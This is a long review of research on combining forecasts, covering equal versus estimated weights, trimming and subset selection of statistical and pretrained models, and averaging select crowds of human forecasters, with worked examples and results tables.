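One simulation combined two models whose best weights were 0.25 and 0.75, using half of each sample to estimate the weights and the other half to test the results. With fewer than 1,000 observations in total, the uncorrected test rejected equal weights less than half the time. When the best weights were closer to equal, it rejected them only about 1 per cent of the time, even with 5,000 observations. A corrected test, which allowed for the separate estimation of models and weights, rejected them 65 per cent of the time.

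In the two-forecast example, eighteen past errors are enough for estimated weights to match equal weights. But even if the optimal weights were known exactly, it would take about 300 test forecasts, or 75 years of quarterly forecasts, for the expected gain of 5.6 per cent to reach two standard errors. A finding of no significant difference therefore often provides very little evidence about which weights are better.

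Low power explains why researchers seldom reject equal weights, but not why the average so often has the lower measured error, as it did in about half of the survey groups. If estimated weights were really better and the tests were too weak to show it, those weights should still have the lower error in most comparisons. Estimation error combined with small gains explains both facts, so it is the better explanation, though weak tests make the puzzle look stronger.

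Frazier and colleagues recommend estimating the models and the weights in one step. They tested this on daily returns of the S&P 500 share index with two volatility models, using a score where higher is better. The usual estimated weights scored 3.346, slightly below the 3.348 of equal weights, while the one-step method scored 3.360 and was significantly better than both. However, the method requires being able to re-estimate whatever produces the forecasts, so a company can't use it to combine its managers' judgments.

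### Recent attempts to beat the average

Lee and Lee start with the average and use regression only to correct it. They tested this on five monthly American series: real income, two measures of consumer prices, industrial production and unemployment. Each of 119 forecasts came from a regression on a single economic variable. They used 480 months to estimate weights and 120 months to test them.

Plain regression weights gave a mean squared error 14 to 106 per cent higher than the average did. By the rule of thumb, estimating 119 weights from 480 months should raise the error by about 25 per cent, but the actual increase was larger in 13 of 15 cases. The rule describes the best case for regression, with stable weights and well-behaved errors, which is unlikely over four decades of economic data.

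The corrected averages did much better at short horizons. Lee and Lee tried four ways of estimating the corrections, which gives 20 comparisons at each horizon. The corrected average beat the plain one in 17 of them one month ahead, 12 two months ahead and only 5 three months ahead. Boosting, one of the four methods, makes up to 3,000 tiny adjustments, each based on the forecast whose deviation from the average does most to reduce past errors. It cut the error by 12 to 13 per cent for consumer prices and unemployment one month ahead, but made the forecasts of industrial production almost 9 per cent worse two months ahead.

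They also applied boosting to an earlier idea by Diebold and Shin, in which the regression uses the forecasts themselves instead of their deviations from the average. This version beat the average in 14 of 15 cases, though never by more than 7 per cent. A forecaster who wanted to avoid large losses might prefer it.

In *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, an earlier version of the work, Lee and Lee (2025) tried more elaborate corrections that included one or two further patterns shared by many of the forecasts. These brought no further improvement, perhaps because errors in estimating the patterns offset any gain.

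These results show that forecasters can beat the average with 40 years of monthly data and strong limits on how far the weights can move. Few businesses have records that long. The most accurate method also varied across series and horizons, and a forecaster would have had to choose one in advance.

Constraining the weights can also limit the damage from estimation. Zou and colleagues compare the effects of requiring regression weights to sum to one, to lie between zero and one, or both. They divide the expected squared error into an unpredictable part, the squared bias of the combined forecast, and its variance. Looser constraints always fit past data at least as well as tighter ones and generally reduce bias. But unconstrained weights tend to fail because of variance on new data, and a close fit to past data is little guide to that variance.

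Dropping the requirement that weights sum to one can also make the combined forecast wrong when every individual forecast is right. If the weights sum to 0.95 and every forecast is correct at 200, the combined forecast is 190. This error persists when the outcome stays high for several months.

Banning negative weights can help even when the true optimal weights are negative. Zou and colleagues cite Jagannathan and Ma (2003), who found that the ban has the same effect as reducing some of the estimated covariances. Forecasts whose estimated covariances are very high, partly by chance, are most likely to get negative weights, so the ban offsets some of the estimation error.

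### When are equal weights enough?

Elliott and Liao's comparison suggests using equal weights unless the expected gain from better ones exceeds (n − 1)/T, where n is the number of forecasts and T is the number of past errors. With ten forecasts and 60 past errors, the expected gain would have to exceed 15 per cent.

This comparison requires the true gain, but a forecaster sees only the gain on past data. Regression weights always fit the data used to estimate them at least as well as equal weights do, so the measured gain overstates the true gain by about (n − 1)/T. Estimating the weights also adds about (n − 1)/T to the error of new forecasts, so the measured gain should be at least 2(n − 1)/T, or 30 per cent in this example. The AIC gives about the same threshold because its penalty of 2 for each parameter corrects for both effects.

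Another option is the corrected test by Frazier and colleagues, which keeps equal weights unless the evidence against them is strong. They don't recommend it for every case, since a more powerful test may exist. A test protects against abandoning equal weights by mistake, but a forecaster who wants the lowest expected error has no reason to favour either equal or unequal weights so heavily.

Equal and estimated weights can also be combined. In the two-forecast example with 18 past errors, each has an expected error variance of 0.931. Moving the estimated weight halfway to 0.5 halves its standard error and leaves it, on average, half as far from the best weight as equal weights are. The expected error variance falls to about 0.907, lower than with either method alone. In Elliott and Liao's simulations, weights pulled towards equality were at least as accurate as equal weights in all four rows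 of the table, although the gain was tiny in two of them.

When the record is short, these rules nearly always result in the simple average. With five forecasts and two years of monthly errors, the loss from estimating the weights is 4/24, or 17 per cent, and unequal weights will seldom gain that much when the forecasts are of similar quality.

### From choosing weights to choosing a pool

Dropping a forecast because of its past errors also relies on estimates, so it can go wrong in the same way. In the two-forecast example, someone who kept only the forecast with the better record over 18 periods would pick the worse one about 16 per cent of the time. The expected error variance of this approach would be about 1.08, well above the 0.931 of the plain average.

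Choosing a subset usually adds less error than estimating every weight, because the forecaster compares only equally weighted averages. With seven forecasts and random correlations, Elliott and Liao's subset search had an error 2.6 per cent higher than the plain average's, and regression weights had one 4.8 per cent higher. The subset search did worse than the plain average because dropping forecasts could improve little on it.

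Elliott's method helped in the last row of the table, where six of the eight forecasts were near copies of each other and the best plan was to average the other two. Elliott designed the method for this kind of case.

The evidence for equal weights concerns how to weight a given pool of forecasts, and it doesn't show that the pool is a good one. If six of eight forecasts are near copies of each other, equal weights give three-quarters of the total weight to what is really one opinion. Whoever collected the forecasts chose that weighting, perhaps without noticing. Much of the evidence also comes from surveys of professionals with similar accuracy, so few of the forecasts were bad enough to need dropping. A company that averages every method in its software can't assume the same of its own forecasts.

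## Do chosen subsets beat the complete average of statistical forecasts?

A company whose software offers 30 forecasting models could average all 30 with equal weights, or average only those with the best records. A fair test would form both averages from the same candidate set, use equal weights in each, and score both on new data. Few studies do exactly this. Many also change the weights when they drop forecasts, or compare combinations only with single models.

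### Pools picked at random

Makridakis and Winkler (1983), in *Averages of Forecasts*, tested how the number and choice of methods affect the accuracy of a simple average. As they added methods, accuracy improved and varied less from one set of methods to another, so averaging many methods reduced the risk of picking a poor set.

Both findings follow partly from arithmetic. Take one outcome and n forecasts of it, form every possible pool of m forecasts, and calculate the squared error of each pool's mean. The average of these squared errors is:

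squared error of the complete average + (V/m) × (n − m)/(n − 1)

Here V is the variance of the n forecasts around their mean. The added term shrinks as m grows and reaches zero when the pool contains every forecast, so on average a random pool can't beat the complete average. With 30 forecasts, a random pair achieves 52 per cent of the gain from averaging all 30 instead of using one, a random five 83 per cent, and a random ten 93 per cent. Larger pools are also more alike because they overlap more. Any two pools of nine drawn from ten methods share at least eight, while two pairs may share none.

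A chosen pool therefore starts at a small disadvantage, which it can overcome only if past accuracy helps predict future accuracy. Winkler and Makridakis found early evidence that it can. Their companion article, *The Combination of Forecasts* (the same title as Bates and Granger's), compared five ways of estimating weights, and two of them gave more accurate forecasts than the plain average of the same methods.

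### Pools from 30 models

Kourentzes and colleagues tested chosen pools on 2,426 series from four sources: 1,020 monthly series from the M3 forecasting competition, 323 monthly inventory series from the Federal Reserve's database, 229 weekly sales series from a British maker of household and personal care products, and 854 daily sales series from an American supermarket chain. They chose the pools from the full family of 30 exponential smoothing models, which differ in their trend, seasonal pattern and type of error.

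They held back the last 36 observations of each series for testing, and forecast up to 18 periods ahead from 19 successive dates. For each series, they divided a method's mean absolute error by that of the single model with the best AICc, a version of the AIC adjusted for short series. They took the geometric mean of these ratios across series, so a score of 0.98 means the method's error was on average about 2 per cent lower than that of the model chosen by AICc.

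In the table, "weighted" means that each weight is inversely proportional to the model's mean squared error in a validation period.

| Method | M3 | Inventories | Manufacturer | Supermarket | All series |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest validation error | 0.991 | 1.016 | 1.009 | 1.019 | 1.006 |
| All 30, weighted | 0.955 | 1.020 | 1.002 | 1.021 | 0.991 |
| Best quarter, weighted | 0.966 | 0.991 | 1.002 | 0.994 | 0.983 |
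| Best half, weighted | 0.958 | 0.988 | 1.000 | 1.007 | 0.983 |
| Forecast islands, weighted | 0.967 | 0.994 | 0.998 | 1.005 | 0.987 |
| All 30, equal weights | 1.033 | 1.077 | 1.019 | 1.041 | 1.040 |
| Best subset averaging | 0.991 | 1.033 | 1.041 | 1.037 | 1.017 |

Over all the series, the weighted pools did best. Their average rank was significantly better than that of either selecting one model or weighting all 30. But keeping the best quarter of the models lowered the error by only 0.8 per cent compared with weighting all 30.

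The overall figures also combine opposite results. On the M3 series, weighting all 30 models scored 0.955 and beat every pool. Without those series, the scores implied by the table are about 1.018 for weighting all 30 and 0.995 for the best quarter, which did better by more than 2 per cent.

Choosing a pool made less difference when Kourentzes and colleagues used Akaike weights based on the AICc. Combining all 30 models gave an overall score of 0.987, and every pool scored 0.986 or 0.987, because these weights are close to zero for unsuitable models. The full combination had the best average rank, significantly ahead of three of the four pools tested. A company that uses only exponential smoothing could therefore get within 0.4 per cent of the best result in the study without choosing a cut-off.

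Equal weights on all 30 models scored 1.040, worse than selecting one model by AICc, and they were worse in each of the four data sets. Weights inversely proportional to squared error usually stay close to equal, yet here they reduced the error by 4.7 per cent, so some of the models must have forecast very poorly.

Kourentzes and colleagues don't report results for equal weights within a pool of top-ranked models. The best quarter's advantage over the equal-weight complete average, 0.983 against 1.040, therefore combines the effects of dropping models and weighting the rest, so the study can't show whether choosing a subset alone beats the complete average.

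Best subset averaging comes closest to testing this, because it gives equal weights to a subset chosen for the past accuracy of its average. It scored 1.017, about 2 per cent better than the complete average, although it did worse on the manufacturer's series. The search covered only a random sample of the more than a billion possible subsets, which may have reduced its accuracy.

### Equal weights before and after dropping

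Wang, Kang and Li compared equally weighted averages of forecasts with and without trimming, using 103,826 series from the M, M3 and M4 forecasting competitions. Their trimming method considered robustness, accuracy and diversity.

They tried two candidate sets. One contained exponential smoothing models, six for yearly series and 15 for other series. The other contained nine methods of different kinds, from a neural network to the naive forecast, which repeats the last observation. The table gives the mean absolute scaled error, which is a method's mean absolute error divided by the average error of a naive or seasonal naive forecast on past data.

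| Candidates and data | Complete average | Only unstable forecasts dropped | Full trimming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing, M | 1.693 | 1.685 | 1.600 |
| Exponential smoothing, M3 | 1.387 | 1.383 | 1.399 |
| Exponential smoothing, M4 | 1.574 | 1.535 | 1.520 |
| Nine methods, M | 1.709 | 1.698 | 1.634 |
| Nine methods, M3 | 1.382 | 1.356 | 1.389 |
| Nine methods, M4 | 1.656 | 1.623 | 1.518 |

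Across all three competitions, full trimming lowered the error by 3.3 per cent with the exponential smoothing models, from 1.570 to 1.518, and by 8.1 per cent with the nine methods, from 1.650 to 1.516. These overall results almost entirely reflect M4, which supplied nearly all of the series. On the M3 series, the complete average beat full trimming with both candidate sets.

The middle column uses only the first step of the method, which removes forecasts whose errors vary unusually in size. This step alone beat the complete average in all six rows. Going beyond it improved the results further on M and M4 but not on M3.

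Trimming for diversity as well as accuracy helped little. When Wang, Kang and Li trimmed for accuracy alone, the overall errors were 1.519 and 1.516, practically the same as with the full method. With the exponential smoothing models, the full method was more accurate in 49 to 53 per cent of the series for which the two rules chose different pools, depending on how much the candidates disagreed. Trimming for diversity alone was much worse than not trimming, with errors of 1.749 and 2.244, because the forecasts that differ most from the others include the very bad ones.

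A small number of series probably account for much of the gain on M4. The scaled error has no upper limit, so a few very bad forecasts can raise its average a lot. The symmetric percentage error can't exceed 200 per cent, and with the exponential smoothing models it fell by only 1.1 per cent on M4, compared with 3.4 per cent for the scaled error. But trimming did more than prevent rare large errors, because full trimming also had a significantly better average rank than the complete average across all frequencies, and ranks aren't affected by the size of the worst errors.

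### Small sets and single models

*A Simple Combination of Univariate Models* (Petropoulos and Svetunkov, 2020) describes an M4 competition entry that took the median of the forecasts from four statistical models, two of them forms of exponential smoothing. The entry came sixth overall for point forecasts, second on the weekly series and third on the quarterly series.

Another very simple combination came third on the yearly series. *Fast and accurate yearly time series forecasting with forecast combinations* (Shaub, 2020) concludes that it did well by avoiding poor forecasts, not by beating the best individual models.

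Both entries combined every forecast in their sets, but forecasters had picked those sets by hand. The entries' success doesn't show whether a subset would have done better.

In *Why do some combinations perform better than others?*, Lichtendahl and Winkler (2020) took the nine methods behind the best combination in M4, screened out those with low accuracy or highly correlated errors, and took a trimmed mean of the rest. This was almost as accurate as the best combination, which used all nine, and easier to implement.

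It also had a lower accuracy risk (the risk of a bad forecast) than either the best combination or the plain mean of all nine methods. A trimmed mean of all nine did too, so the lower risk may come from the combination operator rather than the screening.

A combination can rank well overall without consistently beating its component methods. Koning and co-authors (2005) re-examined the M3 competition, which included one combination. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (Kim, Byun and colleagues, 2026) reports that this combination beat two of its three component methods only a little more than half the time, and that Koning and co-authors judged the competition's conclusion about combining unproven.

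Economic forecasts show the same contrast between average results and results for individual series. *Forecast Pooling for European Macroeconomic Variables* (Marcellino, 2004) compared 58 forecasts for each of about 500 economic variables from euro-area countries. An earlier version, *Forecast Pooling for Short Time Series of Macroeconomic Variables*, reports 16 combined forecasts. The combinations did well on average. Single non-linear models beat them on several series but did badly on others, so the single models did worse on average.

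If combining helps because it protects against sudden shifts, as Hendry and Clements propose, combinations should have a larger advantage on unstable series. Marcellino found that they did perform better there, but only slightly.

With 58 candidates, at least one will often beat the average on a given series, partly by luck, but this helps only a forecaster who can identify it beforehand. *From Many Models, One* (2025) includes simulations with sets of 10, 100 and 200 forecasts. With 100 observations to learn from, the plain average had a squared error only 0.5 per cent higher than the forecast that turned out best in hindsight. Compared with that same forecast, the error was 2.8 per cent higher when always using whichever forecast had been most accurate so far, and 1.9 per cent lower when using weights based on recent squared errors.

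### When the weights do the dropping

Kourentzes and colleagues found pooling almost unnecessary when they used Akaike weights. Li, Kang and colleagues (2022) found in *Feature-based intermittent demand forecast combinations* that weights learned from thousands of series can have the same effect. Demand is intermittent when many periods have no sales, as is common with spare parts. They tested 12 candidate methods on 5,000 monthly series from the Royal Air Force (RAF) and 30,490 daily sales series from Walmart stores.

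A machine-learning model set the weights for each series. One version used nine features of the series, such as the length of the run of zeros at its end, and another used how much the candidates' forecasts differed. Li and colleagues then tried three ways of reducing the candidate set: forecast islands, a screen for error correlations above 0.95, and a LASSO. The table gives the scaled root mean squared errors, with a 12-month horizon for the RAF forecasts.

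| Data and basis of the weights | No pooling | Islands | Correlation screen | LASSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAF, features | 0.562 | 0.600 | 0.562 | 0.561 |
| RAF, differences | 0.563 | 0.597 | 0.561 | 0.560 |
| Walmart, features | 0.783 | 0.787 | 0.783 | 0.784 |
| Walmart, differences | 0.779 | 0.783 | 0.781 | 0.782 |

None of the three methods significantly improved accuracy, and forecast islands raised the error on the RAF series by 6 to 7 per cent. The islands method removed the weakest candidates, but Li and colleagues found that poor performers such as the naive forecasts were important to the combination.

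A likely reason is that parts go out of use. After a run of zeros the naive forecast is zero, which is right for a part that nobody orders any more, while methods that adapt more slowly still predict some demand. The run of zeros at the end of a series was also among the most important features for setting the weights. A method that is poor on average can therefore be the best for a recognisable group of series.

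The results on the RAF series don't support equal weights. The plain average of all 12 methods had an error of 0.618, worse than every learned combination in the table and slightly worse than the best single method, which had an error of 0.603.

Taylor and Wang's financial risk study can be used to compare equal and unequal weights in sets of different sizes. They forecast two measures of how bad the worst 2.5 per cent of days would be on six stock markets, and tested the forecasts on 1,800 days. Besides the full set of 90 methods, they formed sets of 27, 14 and 6 by judgement, looking for methods that were varied and accurate. The table gives the percentage improvement over a simple benchmark, averaged over the six markets and five scoring rules.

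| Combination | 90 methods | 27 | 14 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method with the best record | 13.5 | 13.7 | 14.3 | 14.5 |
| Plain average | 14.1 | 13.8 | 14.0 | 13.6 |
| Mean without the extremes at both ends | 14.0 | 13.8 | 14.0 | 13.8 |
| Mean without the mildest forecasts | 14.3 | 14.3 | 14.3 | 14.1 |
| Weighted by past scores | 14.4 | 14.3 | 14.6 | 14.7 |
| Weights chosen to give the best past score | 14.5 | 14.6 | 14.9 | 14.9 |

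The plain average did slightly worse in the smaller sets, while selection and weighting did better. The mix of methods in each set may explain this. Basic methods, such as estimating risk directly from the last 250 days of returns, make up 9 of the 90 methods but 2 of the 6 in the smallest set. Equal weights therefore give them a third of the total weight in that set, and weights based on past scores can reduce that share.

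Removing the mildest forecasts beat the plain average of all 90, but removing equal numbers of forecasts from both ends did no better than that average. Most of the methods underestimated the risk, so trimming only the mildest forecasts corrected an error they shared.

These differences are small. When Taylor and Wang ran a model confidence set test on the combinations of all 90 methods, the plain average stayed in the confidence set in at least five of the six markets under every scoring rule. The gaps widened when they fitted the methods and weights to the latest 900 days instead of 1,800. With six methods picked by experts, the plain average then scored 15.2, clearly worse than the method with the best record (17.1) and weighting by past scores (17.4).

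### Pretrained models and the worst case

A pretrained forecasting model, or time-series foundation model, learns from a large collection of series and can then forecast a new one without further fitting. Forecasters now combine these models with each other and with older methods.

*Which Model, For Which Variable?* (2026) combines 14 models, including the pretrained models Moirai and TiRex-2, to forecast measurements of intensive-care patients. With fitted weights, random subsets of four to six models achieved about 90 per cent of the full set's gain over the best single model, and random subsets of eight achieved 97 per cent.

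The formula for random pools gives similar figures, 81 to 90 per cent for four to six models and 94 per cent for eight, although it assumes equal weights and measures the gain over the average model. So on average, a forecaster could drop six of the 14 models at random and lose very little of that gain.

With only two good candidates, a trained combination may have little advantage over a simple average. *The Simulacrum* (2026) compares a neural network trained to combine two types of statistical model with the equal-weight average of two neural forecasters, one for each type. The trained combination beat the average in only about 49 to 59 per cent of cases, depending on the data set.

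Candidates of uneven quality leave more room for improvement. In *REATS* (2026), a language model trained for the task sets the weights. It reduced squared error by 13.3 per cent compared with the best traditional combination when the candidates were pretrained forecasting models, and by 20.1 per cent when the set was more uneven and included weak and unreliable candidates. *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) also concludes that selection is most useful when the candidates complement each other, though selection depends on limited evidence from the series in question.

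Average accuracy is a poor guide to the worst case. *TS-Fault* (2026) tests 21 individual models on clean data and on data with artificial faults that alter the structure of the series. On clean data, the pretrained models TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai were among the best, and TimesFM had the second-lowest mean squared error, 0.516. On the faulty data, their errors averaged 163, 166 and 153, the highest of all 21 models.

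A ranking based on clean validation data would put these fragile models near the top of a pool. Suppose the three are combined with seven accurate forecasts in an equal-weight average. If only one fails, with a squared error of 163, it adds about 1.6 to the squared error of the average. If all three fail at once in the same direction, they add about 14. The median would stay close to the truth in both cases, because most of the forecasts are still accurate.

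Kim, Byun and colleagues designed a combination to limit the damage. It averages the forecasts of a forecaster that can't be retrained with two corrected versions of them, one with a fixed correction and one with a correction that adapts to recent errors. The weights on all three change as new errors become known.

Tests of the combination covered 28 pairings of seven data sets with four forecasting models, two of them pretrained. In the worst case, the combination's error was 0.15 per cent higher than the original forecaster's, and in the best case it was 11.5 per cent lower. For published forecasts of electricity demand in seven European zones, the combination reduced the average squared error in every zone, while using one correction alone raised it by up to 102 per cent. The method needs a long enough record and corrections that don't change much before their errors become known.

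### What was in the candidate set?

Whether the weak forecasts had already been removed explains much of the disagreement between these studies. Wang, Kang and Li give the cleanest comparison because they applied the same trimming method to two candidate sets on the same series.

The exponential smoothing set was partly screened before any comparison. It excluded models with multiplicative trends, whose forecasts can grow explosively, and, for each series, models with outlying prediction intervals. The set of nine methods was not screened and included two naive forecasts and a random walk. Trimming reduced the error by 3.3 per cent in the screened set and by 8.1 per cent in the unscreened one. The complete average of the unscreened set was 5 per cent worse than that of the screened set before trimming, but the two sets were almost equally accurate afterwards.

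The M3 results fit this pattern too. Kourentzes and colleagues kept all 30 exponential smoothing models, including those with multiplicative trends, and best subset averaging beat the complete average by 4 per cent. With Wang, Kang and Li's screened set of at most 15 models, the complete average beat full trimming by almost 1 per cent. The comparison is rough because the studies used different trimming methods, error measures and selections of M3 series. Wang, Kang and Li also cite Stock and Watson's 1998 study, in which trimming helped when the candidates included non-linear models, which tend to make large errors.

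The complete average of a screened set is also the average of a chosen subset, because someone chose the candidates earlier, often by judgement. Petropoulos and Svetunkov, for example, could have used many models besides their four. The good results of small, simple combinations are therefore evidence for choosing candidates carefully as well as for averaging them.

Screening the candidates once may not be enough, because how well a model forecasts depends on the series. Trimming the same set of exponential smoothing models helped on M4 but not on M3.

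In Wang, Kang and Li's tests, the losses from trimming were smaller than the gains. Full trimming was less than 1 per cent worse than the complete average on M3 and 3 to 8 per cent better on M and M4. Other methods had larger losses. Best subset averaging did 2 per cent worse than the complete average on the manufacturer's sales, and forecast islands did worse by more than that on the RAF's spare parts, where the methods with the worst records were worth keeping.

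## Do a chosen few beat the whole crowd of forecasters?

Anyone choosing among human forecasters has to rely on short, incomplete records. An economist who joined a quarterly survey last year has made only four forecasts, and some of the people who forecast well three years ago have left. A new statistical model doesn't have this problem, because a company can run it on ten years of old data and get a long record of its errors the same day.

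The top of such a ranking can be very unreliable. In January 2006 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Sung Won Sohn had been the most accurate of about 50 economists over the previous six months. Over the next six months, Sohn's forecasts of economic growth and inflation ranked 34th and 32nd. But even when past accuracy can't identify the best forecaster, it may still identify a better-than-average group.

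### Averaging the top few

In *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, Mannes, Soll and Larrick propose ranking people by past accuracy and taking the plain average of the forecasts from the best three to six. They later called such a group a select crowd. In the terms used for models, using only the best person is selection, and using everyone is the complete average.

They tested the idea on 40 sets of laboratory estimates, in which nearly 1,400 people guessed things like temperatures, distances and prices, and on about 28,000 forecasts of six American economic indicators that professional economists made between 1969 and 2009. They ranked people either by their error on the latest question alone or by their errors on all earlier questions. When they ranked economists on all earlier questions, they gave each survey 30 per cent less weight than the one after it. If a top-ranked economist skipped a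 survey, they used the next one in the ranking instead.

The table gives each method's absolute error as a proportion of the average judge's error. The figures for select crowds are averages over groups of two to ten.

| Method | Laboratory estimates | Economic forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Whole crowd | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Best judge on the latest question | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Best judge on the whole record | 0.75 | 0.90 |
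| Select crowd, latest question | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Select crowd, whole record | 0.58 | 0.76 |

Averaging a select crowd was clearly more accurate than following the best judge, however people were ranked. The select crowd and the whole crowd were much closer in accuracy. Select crowds had a lower error in three of the four cases, but the difference was statistically significant only for economists ranked on the latest survey.

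The number of people needed to match or beat the whole crowd depended on how much of their record was used to rank them. In the laboratory data, when people were ranked on one earlier answer, which is weak evidence of skill, it took five to match the crowd, and no group of up to ten beat it. When they were ranked on their whole record, it took two to match the crowd and seven to beat it. Among the economists, it took three to beat the crowd when they were ranked on the latest survey, and six when they were ranked on the longer record.

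Soll (2013), in a talk also called *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, extended the comparison to 90 data sets from economic forecasting and psychology experiments. The small crowd performed well across a wide range of conditions, while neither the whole crowd nor the single expert did. Soll advised ranking people by recent performance and averaging the top five. Mannes, Soll and Larrick published the 90 data sets, along with simulations, in *The wisdom of select crowds* (2014).

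Choosing five forecasters is a rule of thumb. In Fuqua School of Business' *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, Soll describes a version that ranked economists on the previous five quarters. In that version, the ten best were more accurate than the whole crowd, and adding more people eventually made the average worse. Soll says the method is meant for cases with perhaps 30 to 100 people to choose from.

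### When one judge or the whole crowd is better

Mannes and colleagues expect the whole crowd to do well when people differ little in skill, when their estimates often fall on both sides of the truth, and when it is hard to tell who is best. A single judge can beat the crowd when skill varies widely and the best person is easy to identify. In their example, someone goes into cardiac arrest in a restaurant, and the other diners should ask for a doctor rather than take a vote.

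The formula for correlated errors shows that averaging five equally good judges leaves 84 per cent of one judge's error variance if all their errors have a correlation of 0.8. A single judge therefore beats the average of five others only if that judge's error variance is more than 16 per cent lower than theirs. At a correlation of 0.4, it has to be more than 48 per cent lower. A forecaster would also have to know which judge this was.

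Without a track record, people tend to judge expertise on worse evidence. Mannes and colleagues cite studies in which people misjudged who was expert because they were misled by confidence, talkativeness or the amount of information someone had. In *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, the combined predictions of participants who described themselves as extremely knowledgeable were worse than those of the whole sample. In the same study, choosing participants by a knowledge test did not change the accuracy of a simple vote. The test was too easy to separate participants well, since 116 of them got full marks.

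People may also accept a select crowd more readily than an average of everyone. Mannes and colleagues gave 80 students the records of 11 economists from the *Wall Street Journal* survey and paid them for accurate forecasts of a short-term interest rate. When students had to choose between one economist and the average of all 11, they chose one economist 80 per cent of the time. When they could also average any subset, they chose a subset 59 per cent of the time and a single economist only 13 per cent.

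Their choices were still not very good. Only 16 of the 80 students did better than always averaging all the economists, which had a mean error of 0.48 percentage points. Students most often chose two economists, but always averaging the latest top two would have given an error of 0.51. The top three would have given 0.47 and the top six 0.46. In this group, even the best size of select crowd improved on the average of all the economists by only about 4 per cent.

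### Scoring people by what they add

Ranking people by their own accuracy has the weakness already seen with models, because the top five may all make the same mistakes. Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, instead measure how much each person improves the crowd's forecast. They apply this to probabilities of events, such as whether a bill will pass by June. For events that either happen or don't, it works as follows:

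1. Average everyone's probability for a past event, and score the average as 100 − 100 × (outcome − average)². The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 100, and a forecast of 0.5 always scores 75.
2. Leave one person out, average the remaining probabilities and score the event again.
3. Subtract this second score from the first. A positive result means that the person made the crowd more accurate.
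4. Average the differences over all the events that the person forecast. This is the person's contribution.
5. Drop everyone whose contribution isn't positive, and weight the others in proportion to their contributions.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara forecast five events, all of which happen. Four are widely expected and one is a surprise.

| | Ann | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast for each expected event | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
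| Effect on the crowd's score | +2.25 | +2.25 | −3 |
| Forecast for the surprise | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Effect on the crowd's score | −6.75 | −6.75 | +15 |
| Average own score | 86.4 | 86.4 | 82.2 |
| Contribution | +0.45 | +0.45 | +0.60 |
| Weight | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

For the surprise, the three forecasts average 0.3, which scores 51. Without Cara the average is 0.2, which scores 36, so Cara adds 15 points. Cara has the worst record of the three but gets the most weight, because Cara was less wrong when the other two were wrong together.

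The example also shows how unreliable the measure is over a few events. With three expected events instead of four, Ann and Ben would have contributions of zero, and the method would rely on Cara alone because of a single surprise. Budescu and Chen therefore left out anyone who had forecast fewer than ten events. This rule excluded about two-thirds of the people in their main data set.

The data came from a website where 1,233 volunteers forecast 104 current events between July 2010 and January 2012. For each event, Budescu and Chen calculated each forecaster's contribution from all the other events. About 220 of the 420 people with long enough records had positive contributions.

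| Method | People used | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Positive contributors, weighted by contribution | 220 | 88.26 |
| Positive contributors, equal weights | 220 | 86.46 |
| Everyone with ten or more forecasts, equal weights | 420 | 83.73 |
| Everyone, equal weights | 1,233 | 83.62 |
| Best past scores, weighted by past score | 220 | 80.07 |

The second and third rows both use equal weights and differ only in who is included. Dropping half the people reduced the squared error by 17 per cent. Weighting the rest by contribution brought the reduction to 28 per cent.

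The poor result in the last row is surprising because past scores seldom differ by much, so weights proportional to them should be nearly equal and perform about as well as a plain average. The result may have more to do with how Budescu and Chen turned scores into weights than with any general weakness in weighting by track record.

In *Identifying expertise and using it to extract the Wisdom of the Crowds*, an earlier version of the work, Budescu and Chen tested whether the method would appear to work on any data. They replaced the real forecasts with random ones that had the same mean and spread for each event, but in which nobody was consistently better than anyone else. Contribution weighting then scored 81.18 and equal weights 81.42, so the method had no advantage when there were no lasting differences in skill.

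Budescu and Chen ran a more realistic test on 90 new events, updating the contributions each time an event was settled. Contribution weighting beat the plain average on 71 of them. Budescu and Chen put the improvement at 39 per cent, although the mean scores, 87.90 for contribution weighting and 83.56 for the plain average, correspond to a reduction in squared error of about 26 per cent. The method did worse than the plain average on the economic events, where a typical event had forecasts from fewer than ten positive contributors.

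### Choosing from a very large crowd

A study with thousands of forecasters can compare a much wider range of group sizes. *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds*, by Goldstein, McAfee and Suri, used a fantasy football game in which about 2.5 million people managed imaginary teams of real English Premier League players. Each week a manager names one player as captain, whose points count double. The paper treated this choice as a vote for the player likely to do best.

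The study ranked 61,635 managers by a combination of how many seasons they had played and their average finishing position, using only results from before the 2012/13 season. For every group size, it took that many managers from the top of the ranking, found their most popular captain each week, and added up those captains' points over the season.

Copying a random manager's captain would have earned 212 points on average. The whole crowd's choice earned about 280, and every group of the top 10,000 managers or fewer earned more than 300. Yet 93 per cent of those 10,000 managers earned less than 300 with their own choices, so the groups gained from voting as well as from selection. Copying a random manager from the top ten would also have earned about 302 points, with a standard deviation of 20.

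The test covers one season, and a difference of 20 points over 38 weeks could come from a few weeks in which the groups chose different captains. The groups also overlap heavily, so the results for thousands of group sizes are not independent confirmations. The evidence that skill lasts is stronger, since past experience and finishing position explained 23 per cent of the variation in managers' total scores that season.

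Goldstein and colleagues also show that adding people can make a crowd less accurate even if every one of them is better than a coin toss. In their model, voters choose independently between two players. The best voter is right 80 per cent of the time, and each further voter's edge over 50 per cent is 2 per cent smaller than the previous voter's. A majority vote is most accurate with 61 voters, even though the 60th is still right about 59 per cent of the time. With thousands of voters, it is less accurate than the best voter alone.

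Their approximation for large groups gives a simple rule. If k people have edges that add up to E, the group's accuracy depends on E/√k. Adding another person raises this ratio only if that person's edge is more than about E/(2k), which is half the group's average edge. The first 61 voters have an average edge of 17.4 percentage points, and the next voter's edge is 8.7 points, almost exactly half. So a below-average voter can be worth including, unless they are barely better than chance.

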